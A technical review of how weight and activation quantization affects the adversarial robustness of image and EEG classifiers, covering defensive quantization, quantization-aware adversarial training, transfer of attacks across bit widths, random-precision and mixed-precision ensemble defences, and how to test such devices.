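Rounding an activation can remove an attacker's change or enlarge it. A 4-bit quantizer for values from 0 to 1 has 16 levels, so its step is 1/15, or 0.067. A perturbation of 8/255 changes a value by 0.031. If the value is 0.25, both 0.25 and 0.281 round to 0.267, and the change disappears. If the value is 0.28, it rounds to 0.267, but 0.311 rounds to 0.333, so the change more than doubles to a full step. If values are spread evenly between the levels, the change crosses a rounding threshold 47% of the time.

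These odds depend on how much the earlier layers amplify or shrink the change. If five layers each amplify it by a factor of 1.2, it grows from 0.031 to 0.078. That is more than one step, so rounding always turns it into a change of one or two steps. If each layer instead shrinks the change by a tenth, it falls to 0.019 and crosses a threshold only 28% of the time.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured this effect in a wide residual network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They compared the first layer's activations on 128 clean images, $A$, with those on the attacked versions, $A'$, using the distance

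$$D = \frac{\|A - A'\|_2}{\|A\|_2}$$

Rounding the activations to 3 bits reduced this distance for budgets up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger ones. In VGG-16, the distance grew from layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits.

The benefit at small budgets probably depends on where the activations lie. If they were spread evenly, rounding would leave the average size of small changes the same but increase their combined Euclidean length, because it would replace many small changes with a few full steps. But real activations tend to cluster near zero. Lin and colleagues' quantizer covered the range from 0 to 6, so at 3 bits it rounds every activation below 0.43 to zero, and small changes to those activations disappear.

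### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to stop the layers from amplifying changes. During training, they add a penalty on each layer's weight matrix $W_l$ to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \|W_l^{\top}W_l - I\|^2$$

The penalty pulls the singular values of each matrix toward 1. A singular value of 1.2 adds 0.19 to the sum and a value of 2 adds 9, so the penalty is much larger for the values that amplify perturbations most. In a residual network, adding a shortcut to a layer's output can double a perturbation even if neither path amplifies it, so Lin and colleagues replace the addition with a weighted average.

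They first tested the method without adversarial training, on a wide residual network whose activations they rounded to between 1 and 5 bits. Clean accuracy comes before the slash and accuracy under one-step FGSM at 8/255 after it:

| Training | Full precision | 5 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.8 / 39.3 | 94.7 / 30.2 | 92.8 / 14.1 | 42.0 / 9.0 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.001$ | 95.9 / 49.1 | 95.8 / 51.8 | 95.6 / 51.3 | 95.8 / 51.3 |

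Without the penalty, rounding to 5 bits left clean accuracy almost unchanged but lowered FGSM accuracy by 9 points. With the penalty, the rounded networks did slightly better than the full-precision one. Most of the gain came from the penalty, which added 9.8 points at full precision, while rounding added at most 2.7 more.

FGSM is a weak attack, though. Lin and colleagues also ran PGD with ten small steps at 8/255, and they transferred PGD examples from a separately trained VGG-16. In this table, the first figure is for full precision without the penalty and the second for 1-bit activations with it:

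| Training images | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% → 53% | 1% → 4% | 64% → 50% |
| One-step adversarial | 52% → 63% | 43% → 50% | 91% → 92% |
| PGD adversarial | 46% → 53% | 44% → 50% | 83% → 86% |

Without adversarial training, the network had almost no robustness to PGD. Its accuracy rose under the direct attacks but fell by 14 points under transfer attacks, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Lin and colleagues report seeing no such sign, but this is true only of the adversarially trained networks.

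For those networks, the gain of 6 or 7 points under PGD is more credible because transfer accuracy rose too. The gain still combines the effects of the penalty and the rounding, since there is no full-precision adversarially trained network with the penalty to compare against. The tests also didn't include AutoAttack, and gradient masking has misled researchers most often in networks with binary activations.

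Lin and colleagues also rounded the activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to 2 bits without the penalty. Clean accuracy fell from 83.47% to 78.97%, PGD accuracy from 50.51% to 48.90%, and accuracy on transferred examples from 65.58% to 59.44%. Adding a tanh function before the rounding gave 71.03% accuracy under PGD but 61.57% on transferred examples, so the apparent gain from tanh came from gradient masking.

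Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, tried Defensive Quantization and got worse results than Lin and colleagues had reported. They also found that the method's penalty took too much computation in deep and wide networks.

### Rounding the weights layer by layer

Song, Fallon and Li rounded only the weights. If rounding changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and an attack changes its input by $\Delta x$, the layer's output changes by

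$$(W+\Delta W)(x+\Delta x) - Wx = W\Delta x + \Delta W x + \Delta W \Delta x$$

The first term is the effect of the attack, the second is the effect of rounding, and the third is usually negligible. Suppose a weight of 0.37 rounds to 0.4, the input is 1 and the attacker adds 0.03. The attack changes the output by about 0.011, and rounding changes it by 0.03. Rounding has the larger effect here, and it also affects clean images.

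They found that adversarially trained networks lost more from this error than ordinary ones. These are the clean accuracies before and after uniform rounding of the weights to 3 bits:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, MNIST | 99.17% → 98.97% | 98.40% → 42.69% |
| Wide ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 95.00% → 47.92% | 87.27% → 19.84% |

Song and colleagues suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundaries to resist attacks without making them tolerant of changes to the weights. In the last layer of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the largest singular value of $\Delta W$, the change that rounding makes to the weights, was above 2. Rounding could therefore add an error to the layer's output more than twice as long as the layer's input.

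The remedy that Song and colleagues propose doesn't solve the problem. They retrained an ordinary network to widen the margins between images and decision boundaries, and at 3 bits its accuracy was 90.14% on clean images but only 5.9% under PGD. Passing the weights of the last layers through a nonlinear function raised accuracy under PGD to 86.9%. But accuracy on transferred FGSM examples stayed at about 55%, and they describe the function as a form of gradient masking.

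Choosing the precision of each layer separately works much better. The method in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (Song, Ranjan and Li, 2021) starts from an adversarially trained network and handles each layer as follows:

1. Round the layer's weights to 1 bit.
2. Compute the operator norms of the rounded weights and of the rounding error.
3. Add a bit and repeat until the first norm is at most 1.1 times that of the original weights and the second is at most 0.3. If the original norm is 3 or more, allow an error of 1.5.
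4. Do this once with evenly spaced levels and once with logarithmic ones, which are closer together near zero.
5. Keep the version with the smaller rounding error.

Song, Ranjan and Li chose these thresholds by experiment. The method needs no attacks to select the precisions, and it recovered most of what uniform rounding had destroyed on CIFAR-10:

| Weights | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Accuracy on transferred PGD examples |
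|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.3% | 46.8% | 80.6% |
| 3 bits, evenly spaced levels | 19.8% | 17.7% | 16.5% |
| 3 bits, logarithmic levels | 33.9% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Layer-wise | 81.8% | 48.6% | 75.7% |

The layer-wise network used logarithmic levels throughout, with 4 bits in the first, second and last layers, 2 bits in nine layers and 3 bits in the other twenty. This averages 2.8 bits per layer, so the method gained 48 points of clean accuracy over uniform logarithmic rounding mainly by shifting bits to the layers where precision mattered more. Clean accuracy was still 5.5 points below that of the full-precision network. PGD accuracy was slightly above the full-precision figure, but this rise needs a stronger test because accuracy on transferred examples fell.

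### Training with the rounding in place

A network can also adapt to rounding during adversarial training. Quantization-aware adversarial training combines two familiar loops, and the attack has to be made on the rounded network, because that is the one an attacker will face:

1. Train a full-precision network adversarially and keep its most robust checkpoint on held-out images.
2. Insert a quantizer for each layer's weights and activations. Set the ranges by running a small set of training images through the network.
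3. Attack each batch with PGD, using the rounded weights and activations in every forward pass.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, again with rounding, and apply the gradient to the full-precision copy of the weights.
5. After training, discard the full-precision copy and test the network with the integer arithmetic that the chip will use.

For activations between 0 and a limit $a$, the quantizer and its straight-through gradient are

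$$q = \frac{a}{2^b-1}\,\mathrm{round}\Big(\frac{2^b-1}{a}\,\mathrm{clip}(x,0,a)\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial q}{\partial x} \leftarrow \begin{cases}1 & 0<x<a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lin and colleagues got the same effect in one line of code by computing $x + (Q(x) - x)$ and treating the bracket as a constant when computing gradients. A method called PACT also trains the limit $a$, which reduces the damage from a few very large activations.

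The attack needs this substitute gradient only for the activations, since the rounded weights stay fixed while it runs, but the weight update needs it for both weights and activations. However, Bernhard and colleagues warn that the straight-through gradient may not represent the true one. In the 4-bit example, it predicts that rounding will preserve a change of 0.031, but the actual change is either zero or 0.067. The training attack may therefore miss some adversarial examples, so the finished network should also be tested with gradient-free attacks.

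Weights and activations usually need different quantization grids. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, use a grid centered on zero for the weights and a shifted one for the activations, because a centered grid would waste half its levels on negative values, which ReLU never produces. *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (2025) sets the shift from a sample of training images and keeps it fixed throughout training.

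### Rounding afterwards or retraining

Li and colleagues compared the main procedures on one network, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, with the same bit width for weights and activations. For post-training quantization they used a method that places levels closer together where values are dense, and for quantization-aware training they used PACT. Clean accuracy comes before the slash and PGD accuracy at 8/255 after it:

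| Procedure | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network, rounded afterwards | 77.06 / 46.43 | 76.95 / 46.58 | 76.95 / 47.74 | 76.16 / 47.84 |
| Robust start, ordinary retraining | 90.93 / 0.00 | 90.48 / 0.03 | 90.28 / 0.13 | 88.95 / 0.10 |
| Robust start, adversarial retraining | 77.46 / 46.34 | 77.41 / 47.36 | 77.62 / 47.57 | 76.18 / 48.48 |
| Random start, adversarial training | 76.30 / 46.83 | 74.41 / 46.79 | 74.04 / 46.48 | 72.17 / 45.83 |
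| Ordinary start, adversarial retraining | 70.65 / 41.25 | 67.23 / 36.89 | 67.51 / 37.14 | 64.95 / 50.29 |
| Robust start, robust distillation | 76.71 / 47.87 | 76.72 / 48.16 | 76.41 / 48.50 | 74.40 / 45.10 |

At 4 bits or more, simply rounding the robust network worked nearly as well as any other method. At 4 bits, sixty epochs of adversarial retraining left clean accuracy unchanged and raised PGD accuracy by 0.6 points. On this evidence, that gain is too small to justify the computation.

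Retraining on ordinary images removed the robustness almost completely. Thorsteinsson and colleagues got the same result with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 quantized to 8 bits. It had 58.08% robust accuracy without fine-tuning, 57.23% after adversarial fine-tuning and 3.98% after fine-tuning on ordinary images. A standard quantization-aware training script will probably remove a network's robustness, and the higher clean accuracy will make the result look like an improvement.

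The starting weights also affected accuracy. At 4 bits, adversarial training from a robust network gave 4 points more clean accuracy and 2.7 points more PGD accuracy than training from random weights. Starting from an ordinary network gave the lowest clean accuracy, perhaps because Li and colleagues retrained it for only 60 epochs, compared with 200 for networks with random starts. The ordinary start's PGD accuracy was 50.29% at 4 bits, 13 points higher than at 6 bits, so this result needs checking with a stronger attack.

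Thorsteinsson and colleagues are more optimistic about starting from ordinary networks. They quantized these networks to 8 bits, fine-tuned them adversarially for three epochs and reported robustness close to that of full adversarial training. But their full adversarial training lasted only 20 epochs and gave a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10, their wide residual network had 19.99% robust accuracy under AutoAttack's two gradient attacks after full adversarial training, and 20.77% after quantization and fine-tuning. Both figures are less than half the robust accuracy of a well-trained ResNet-18.

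The distillation method in the last row trains the rounded network to imitate the robust full-precision one without generating any attacks. With only 1% of the training images, it reached 47.93% PGD accuracy at 6 bits, but rounding without training gave almost the same accuracy. At 4 bits, rounding without training beat distillation on the full dataset by 2.7 points. Distillation depended heavily on the starting weights. At 4 bits, PGD accuracy was 45.10% when training started from a robust network, 34.58% from random weights and 19.40% from an ordinary network.

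Li and colleagues conclude that robustness falls with fewer bits after post-training quantization, but PGD accuracy in their table rises slightly. The rise is too small to establish a trend in either direction.

### Why earlier papers disagreed

Li and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in whether and when researchers used adversarial training. Perturbation size also matters. They found that in ordinary networks, versions with fewer bits were more accurate under attack at perturbation budgets of 2/255 or less, but at 8/255 every version had essentially zero accuracy.

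This explains why *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tested ImageNet networks without adversarial training, concluded that fewer bits made them more robust. (Li and colleagues cite this paper for the opposite conclusion.) The accuracies are tiny. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (2023), which reports the same pattern, a full-precision ResNet-18 classified 1.30% of images correctly under the worst of several attacks at the smallest budget, and the best 2-bit version classified 5.55% correctly. Networks quantized with LSQ did better under FGSM and PGD but were vulnerable to AutoAttack, so some of the apparent gain was probably masking.

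Error amplification can partly explain why Xiao and colleagues disagree with Lin and colleagues. Rounding removes some small perturbations, which can help when the budget is small, but it enlarges many of those that arise at a budget of 8/255.

The effect of quantization also depends on whether it rounds weights or activations. In Li and colleagues' experiment, rounding only the activations of an ordinary network to 2 bits raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at 1/255 by 33.47 points, while rounding only the weights raised it by 7.31. The larger gain is less reliable because rounding activations can hide gradients, while rounding weights mostly doesn't. Li and colleagues checked the larger gain with AutoAttack, which they call a black-box attack, but three of its four component attacks use gradients.

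Robust networks don't always lose more from rounding than ordinary ones, although Song and colleagues found that they did. With Li and colleagues' post-training method at 4 bits, the ordinary ResNet-20 lost 4.2 points of clean accuracy and the robust one lost 0.9. When both networks were trained from random weights with 4-bit rounding, the ordinary one lost 0.5 points and the adversarially trained one lost 4.1. A robust network may therefore be harder to train at low precision without being harder to round after training.

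Better rounding might also have prevented some of the collapse at 3 bits. In *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026), rounding weights to the nearest 3-bit level reduced an ordinary ResNet-20's clean accuracy from 91.96% to 73.96%, while quantization-aware training reduced it only to 87.92%. There is no equivalent comparison for robust networks.

### Where the loss becomes material

Post-training quantization to 6 or 8 bits lowered the clean accuracy of Li and colleagues' robust network by about 0.1 points and did not lower its PGD accuracy. At 4 bits, clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The loss becomes substantial at 3 bits, where uniform rounding of the weights ruined Song and colleagues' networks and layer-wise rounding lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points. None of Li and colleagues' robust networks trained successfully with 2-bit weights and activations, although Lin and colleagues'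 ResNet-18 trained when only its activations were 2-bit. These limits come from CIFAR-10, and a network with little spare capacity for a harder dataset may reach them at higher bit widths.

Recent work mostly covers other threats. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) trains quantized networks against adversarial patches, small areas of an image that the attacker can alter freely. A patch attack succeeded 23.7% of the time against a 2-bit ImageNet network trained with the paper's method, QADT-R. This suggests that training can protect very low-precision networks against patches, but it doesn't show that these networks resist small changes to every pixel.

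*Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes an experiment by Costa and others in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones. The attackers could see only the network's confidence scores or predicted labels, and rounded outputs give such attackers less information. The experiment also didn't consider weaknesses specific to the hardware. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well 8-bit networks resist an attacker who has a copy of the network.

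Even without an attack, quantization can also reduce accuracy on unusual images more than clean accuracy suggests. *Recti-Q* rounded the weights of vision transformers to 4 bits after training. Accuracy on standard test images fell by less than a point, but one network lost 4.02 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. If a device will process unusual images, its network needs to be tested on them as well as with AutoAttack.

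8-bit post-training quantization is the sensible first attempt for most robust networks. If the chip requires 4 bits, carefully rounding a robust checkpoint may still be enough, and adversarial retraining is worth trying only if AutoAttack shows a drop in robust accuracy larger than the spread between runs. Below 4 bits, the first change should be to give the first and last layers more precision.

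## Attacks across precisions and networks that switch bit width

Some devices run one network at several bit widths, for example dropping from 8 bits to 4 when the battery is low. An adversarial example made at one width often fails at another. Several defences rely on this by choosing the width at random or by taking a majority vote across networks of different precision. These defences can stop an attacker who prepares for the wrong width, but one who knows all the widths can target all of them at once.

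### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each source, the network on which the attacker makes the examples, and a column for each target, the network that has to classify them. *Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks* (2019) trained one network to run at five precisions and attacked it with one-step FGSM at a budget of 0.007, or about 1.8/255. These are the accuracies that remained:

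| Attack made at | Run at 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 75.65% | 83.87% | 84.78% | 84.87% | 84.25% |
| 2 bits | 79.45% | 74.91% | 78.18% | 78.77% | 78.55% |
| 4 bits | 81.22% | 78.18% | 72.93% | 74.27% | 75.85% |
| 8 bits | 81.58% | 78.65% | 74.28% | 73.32% | 76.06% |
| Full precision | 81.95% | 80.46% | 78.26% | 78.33% | 75.41% |

The diagonal shows direct attacks, and the other entries show transfer attacks. At 8 bits, the network had 84.87% accuracy on adversarial examples made at 1 bit but 73.32% on those made at 8 bits. Transfer between 4 and 8 bits was nearly complete, with accuracy only 1.0 to 1.4 points higher than under a direct attack. The lowest figure in every column is on the diagonal, as expected without gradient masking.

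The entries also depend on the target's clean accuracy, since a network that misclassifies many clean images will have low accuracy under any attack. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, remove this effect by counting only images that both networks classify correctly. Their metric is

$$TM = \frac{f_{st}}{f_{ss}}$$

where $f_{ss}$ is the number of adversarial examples that fool the source and $f_{st}$ is the number of those that also fool the target. If 900 examples fool the source and 300 of them fool the target, the metric is 0.33.

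Bernhard and colleagues trained separate networks, without adversarial training, at full precision and at each width from 1 to 4 bits. Adversarial examples made with FGSM, BIM and SPSA transferred poorly between the full-precision and quantized networks, and between bit widths. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) also found poor transfer in adversarially trained networks, even between versions made by rounding a single network to different precisions. The single-network result is more useful for a device, which usually stores only one set of weights.

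### Why the examples fail

Rounding can erase a perturbation at one bit width and preserve it at another, which Bernhard and colleagues call the quantization shift. In the earlier example of error amplification, an attacker raises an activation from 0.28 to 0.311. The two values round to different levels at 4 bits, but both round to 0.286 at 3 bits, which erases the change. Conversely, a rise from 0.20 to 0.231 crosses a rounding threshold at 3 bits but not at 4.

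The networks may also respond to different changes in the input. Bernhard and colleagues compared input gradients at different precisions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Most values were close to 0, and they were lowest when one network was fully binary.

When attacks transfer poorly between two networks trained separately at different precisions, precision may not be the cause, because separately trained networks differ even at the same precision. It therefore makes sense to first measure transfer between two copies at the same precision. Ravikumar and colleagues trained ten full-precision copies of each architecture on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. PGD examples transferred between copies about 90% of the time for ResNet-18 but 59% for VGG11. When they varied the precision of weights and activations, the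 pattern of transfer depended so much on the dataset and architecture that they gave no general recommendation.

Quantization noise can also mask a perturbation's effect at the output. Suppose an attack at 4 bits puts the wrong class ahead by 0.1, and switching to 6 bits shifts the gap between the two classes by a random amount, uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3. The shift restores the correct label a third of the time. An attack that puts the wrong class ahead by 0.5 would survive any such shift.

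Adversarial examples that barely cross the decision boundary transfer badly. Between the copies of ResNet-18, 3.9% of Carlini-Wagner examples transferred when the attack stopped just past the boundary. When the attack had to reach a large margin, 83% transferred, but the perturbations were more than five times as long. Minimum-norm attacks therefore suit transfer tests poorly, although they work well for drawing robustness curves.

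### Transfer in one direction only

Ravikumar and colleagues found that adversarial examples can transfer between networks much more easily in one direction than in the other. Examples made on VGG networks fooled ResNets more often than the reverse. Examples made on networks that round each input pixel to 2 bits also fooled other networks far more often than examples made on other networks fooled the 2-bit-input networks.

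A count of thresholds suggests why. Two bits give four levels and three thresholds. If pixel values are spread evenly over 256 brightness levels, a change of 8 crosses a threshold for fewer than one value in ten, so the 2-bit network never registers most of a borrowed perturbation. A full-precision network registers all of it. (Rounding the input does not make the network itself smaller, and at 2 bits it lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 93.3% to 88.2%.)

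Ravikumar and colleagues also report a less convincing asymmetry, that adversarial examples transfer well from networks trained with SGD to networks trained with Adam, two standard optimizers, but not the other way. With the Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet-18, the transfer rate was 88% from SGD to Adam and 15% from Adam to SGD, but the perturbations made on the SGD networks were almost four times as large. Under PGD, which applies the same limit on perturbation size in both directions, the rates were 92% and 95%, a slight reversal. On VGG11, a real difference remained under PGD, with 78% in one direction and 64% in the other.

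For a device with several precisions, these results mean that measuring how attacks transfer from higher to lower precision cannot replace measuring how they transfer from lower to higher. Testing the 4-bit version on adversarial examples made with the full-precision network reveals little about attacks made with the 4-bit version against the full-precision one.

### Random precision training and inference

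*Double-Win Quant* turns poor transfer into a defence. The simplest version takes an adversarially trained network and rounds it to a randomly chosen precision for each prediction. Training with random precision is meant to reduce transfer further:

1. Choose a set of bit widths. Keep one shared copy of the weights, but give each width its own normalization statistics.
2. For each batch, draw a width at random and round the weights and activations to it.
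3. Attack the batch with PGD at that width.
4. Update the shared weights and the normalization values for that width.
5. After training, draw a new width for every prediction.

The separate statistics are necessary because rounding changes the distribution of the activations. Batch normalization subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 at 8 bits, but 0.8 and 1.4 at 2 bits. If the 2-bit activations were normalized with the 8-bit statistics, they would have a mean of 0.3 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of 1, and later layers would add to the error. Each extra set is small. In ResNet-18, it contains four numbers for each of 4,800 normalized channels, which is about 0.2% of the number of weights.

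A device can store the shared weights at full precision and round them as needed, but this loses the storage savings of quantization. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) note that earlier methods stored 8-bit weights instead but lost accuracy because all the bit widths shared the same quantization parameters. They propose Double Rounding to avoid this trade-off between storage and accuracy.

*Double-Win Quant* claims that its quantized networks are much more robust than their full-precision counterparts. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) combines random switching with a chip designed to run at many precisions. Its energy savings come from simulations comparing this chip with other accelerators, so they don't measure what an existing device would save by switching at random.

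Nagel and colleagues' estimate of the savings implies that the computation needed for matrix multiplication grows with the square of the bit width. Choosing at random, with equal probability, among 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 bits would then take roughly 59% as much computation as always using 8 bits, but 2.4 times as much as always using 4. Random switching therefore saves energy only if the alternative is a fixed width near the top of the range. If a 4-bit network is accurate enough, switching has to add enough robustness to justify the extra computation.

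### Attacking every width at once

Suppose a device picks one of four bit widths at random for each image. Its transfer matrix has 50% robust accuracy on the diagonal and 70% everywhere else. An attacker who makes the example at one width matches the device's choice a quarter of the time, so the expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 50\% + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 70\% = 65\%$$

This looks 15 points better than a fixed width. But the 70% only describes perturbations that the attacker optimized for one width and then tried on the others. Nothing in the matrix says how many images have a perturbation that works at all four. To look for one, the attacker can follow the averaged gradient:

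$$\nabla_x \bar L = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b} \nabla_x L_b(x+\delta,\, y)$$

where $L_b$ is the loss at bit width $b$. This is expectation over transformation with an exact average in place of random samples, since there are only four choices.

A small example shows how the joint attack can succeed where transfer fails. All four widths use one shared pixel, and each also uses one pixel of its own. Changing the shared pixel by the full budget lowers the true class's lead by 1 at every width, and changing a width's own pixel by the same amount lowers the lead by 2 at that width only. The true class starts with a lead of 2.5 at every width. An attack on one width changes the two pixels it uses and lowers its lead by 3, which fools it, but the other three widths lose only 1 and stay correct. The averaged gradient is nonzero for all five pixels, so an attack that follows it changes all five and fools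 every width.

In this example, the cosine similarity between the gradients of any two widths is only 0.2. Poorly aligned gradients therefore don't prevent a joint attack. A per-pixel budget lets the attacker change every pixel by the full amount, so changing a pixel to attack one width doesn't reduce the budget for the other pixels. The attacker has to compromise only on pixels that attacks on different widths would change in opposite directions. An $\ell_2$ budget makes a joint attack harder because the attacker has to divide the total change among the pixels.

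Accuracy under a joint attack still cannot fall below the average of the widths' true direct robust accuracies, as with switching between subnetworks. If the diagonal figures are accurate, the random device's robust accuracy is between 50% and 65%, and only a joint attack can narrow the range. If the direct attacks were too weak, its robust accuracy could be below 50%.

The *Any-Precision* matrix shows that random switching can bring little real gain. If the device chose among the five precisions at random, with equal probability, the strongest single-precision attack would be the one made at 4 bits, leaving 76.5% accuracy on average. The direct attacks left 74.4% on average. A device fixed at 1 bit had 75.65% accuracy under direct attack, so on these FGSM figures random switching could beat it by at most 0.8 points.

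Averaging the gradients can make the joint attack weaker than it needs to be, because the network with the largest gradient may decide the direction alone. Suppose the four gradients for one pixel are 10, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is 1.75, so the attack raises the pixel, although three of the four widths would be easier to fool if it were lower. Ravikumar and colleagues average the signs instead:

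$$d = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_i)\Big)$$

In the example, the signs average −0.5, so the attack lowers the pixel's value. Averaging the signs takes no more computation than averaging the gradients, and it raised the attack's success rate by a factor of up to 1.56. The advantage was clearest at small budgets, and at a budget of about 0.03 (close to 8/255) the other attacks did nearly as well. A variant that changed only the pixels on which all the networks agreed worked less well as the number of networks grew.

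*2-in-1 Accelerator* includes an attack on the averaged output of all its precisions, which is the right kind of test. The result under this attack should be compared with that of the best fixed-width network, not the full-precision one. For Fu and colleagues' random tickets, the choice of attack changed the result by 12 points.

### Ensembles of mixed precision

A device can run networks at several precisions and combine their predictions by majority vote. EMPIR (Sen et al., 2020) does this for CIFAR-10 with three networks: one at full precision, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2-bit weights and activations. The two quantized networks add about 19% to the storage that the full-precision weights take, so EMPIR does not compress the model.

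An attacker has to fool only two of the three networks in the ensemble. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that the original evaluation used standard gradient-based attacks on the ensemble and did not explicitly analyse adaptive ones. According to Ravikumar and colleagues, each step of the original attack averages the gradients of only the networks that voted for the winning class. This may weaken the attack, because if one network has been fooled while the other two still vote for the true class, the attack ignores the fooled network, and later steps can accidentally make it classify the input correctly again.

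*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* started from the hypothesis that EMPIR's low-precision layers masked gradients. The planned attack was gradient descent on the whole ensemble, with gradients passed correctly through every layer. The paper's attacks circumvented all thirteen defences it examined, including EMPIR.

Bernhard and colleagues combined their full-precision network with the four quantized ones in a voting system. On CIFAR-10, the system labelled an image only if at least four of the five networks agreed. It labelled 87% of clean test images, and 90% of those labels were correct. If unlabelled images count as errors, its clean accuracy was about 78%, compared with 89% for the full-precision network alone.

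Bernhard and colleagues measure success on attacked images by defence accuracy, which counts refusals to give a label as successes. For BIM examples made on the full-precision network, defence accuracy was 44%. The system labelled 65% of these examples, and 56% of all the examples received a wrong label, so about six of every seven labels were wrong. Even without a joint attack, 37% of the FGSM examples that fooled the 2-bit network also fooled the other four. They acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the network.

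Ravikumar and colleagues built their ensembles from networks between which attacks transferred poorly. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, their ensemble of a full-precision network, a network with 1-bit input and a network with 2-bit input was 8.43 times as robust as the full-precision network alone. But it was only 1.30 times as robust as the 1-bit-input network, which was therefore about 6.5 times as robust as the full-precision one. Most of the gain came from rounding the input coarsely rather than from voting.

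### Direct robustness and resistance to transfer

A network's direct robustness is its accuracy when the attacker has an exact copy of it, and its resistance to transfer is its accuracy when the attacker has only a related network. A network can have one without the other. Transfer attacks are realistic, because a manufacturer may compress a publicly available network and keep the compressed version secret.

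Rehman and Shafique measured both on their brain-signal decoders, which had no adversarial training. Pruning half of EEGNet's weights or rounding it to 8 bits left its PGD accuracy at 22% to 24%. To compare transfer, they divided the accuracy lost to borrowed examples by the accuracy lost to a direct attack:

$$TE = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{direct}}}$$

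A value of 1 means that borrowed examples work as well as direct ones. The similarity column gives the cosine between the gradients of the full-precision and compressed networks:

| Compressed network | From full precision | To full precision | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, half the weights pruned | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| EEGNet, 8 bits, rounded after training | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
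| ShallowConvNet, half the weights pruned | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8 bits, rounded after training | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Adversarial examples transferred between the full-precision and pruned networks did less damage than direct attacks for all nine people in the study, in both directions. The difference was small, at about 1.3 points of accuracy in one direction and 2.5 in the other for EEGNet, so an attacker with the full-precision network would lose little. Transfer between full precision and 8 bits was almost perfect, so a device that switched between those two settings at random would gain almost no protection.

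For all nine people, pruning lowered gradient similarity more than 8-bit rounding did, which fits this pattern. But Rehman and Shafique don't treat this as proof of the cause, because differences in gradient similarity from person to person did not consistently predict differences in transfer. The result also doesn't contradict that of Bernhard and colleagues, whose networks used at most 4 bits and had separately trained weights.

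Pruning 70% of EEGNet's weights gave it the highest PGD accuracy of all, 24.01%. But its clean accuracy had fallen to 25.96%, about what guessing among four classes would give, so the attack had little accuracy left to remove.

### Testing a device that changes precision

If the battery level determines the precision, the choice is not random, and an attacker may be able to wait for the weakest setting or drain the battery to cause it. An average over settings then says little about the risk. The device needs these tests:

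1. Measure clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at every setting, with the normalization statistics that belong to it. Use straight-through gradients wherever the network rounds activations, and report the lowest robust accuracy.
2. Fill in the whole transfer matrix, in both directions. If borrowed examples beat the direct attack at some setting, the direct attack there needs fixing before its result can count.
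3. Attack all the settings together, averaging both the gradients and their signs. Report the average accuracy and also the share of images that stay correct at every setting, which matters if the attacker can try the same image repeatedly.
4. Repeat the attacked images on the device itself, because its arithmetic may differ from the simulation.
5. Measure the energy per prediction at every setting.

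Rehman and Shafique ran the fourth test for 8-bit rounding on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer made by Nvidia. For EEGNet, average accuracy under PGD was nearly the same in simulation (27.58%) as on the device (27.78%), but some individual labels differed. The two gave the same label for 97.84% of the attacked inputs with EEGNet and 94.98% with ShallowConvNet.

Their power measurements show why the fifth test is necessary. With 8-bit arithmetic, ShallowConvNet took 26% less time per prediction than at full precision and drew 21% less power, so each prediction used about 42% less energy. EEGNet took 2.09 times as long at almost the same power, so each prediction used roughly twice as much energy. One of its layers had fallen back to 32-bit arithmetic, and the device probably spent the extra time converting numbers between formats.

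## Combining pruning, quantization and guarantees in one pipeline

A deployable network often needs both pruning and quantization. Their savings don't simply multiply, though, and neither step automatically preserves a proof of robustness.

### A working order

The results for the separate methods support this order:

1. Start with the most robust dense network available, using the checkpoint that does best under attack on held-out images.
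2. Prune whole filters if the chip cannot skip zeros, or single weights if it can.
3. Fine-tune the remaining weights on adversarial images.
4. Round the weights and activations to 8 bits, using a small set of training images to set the ranges.
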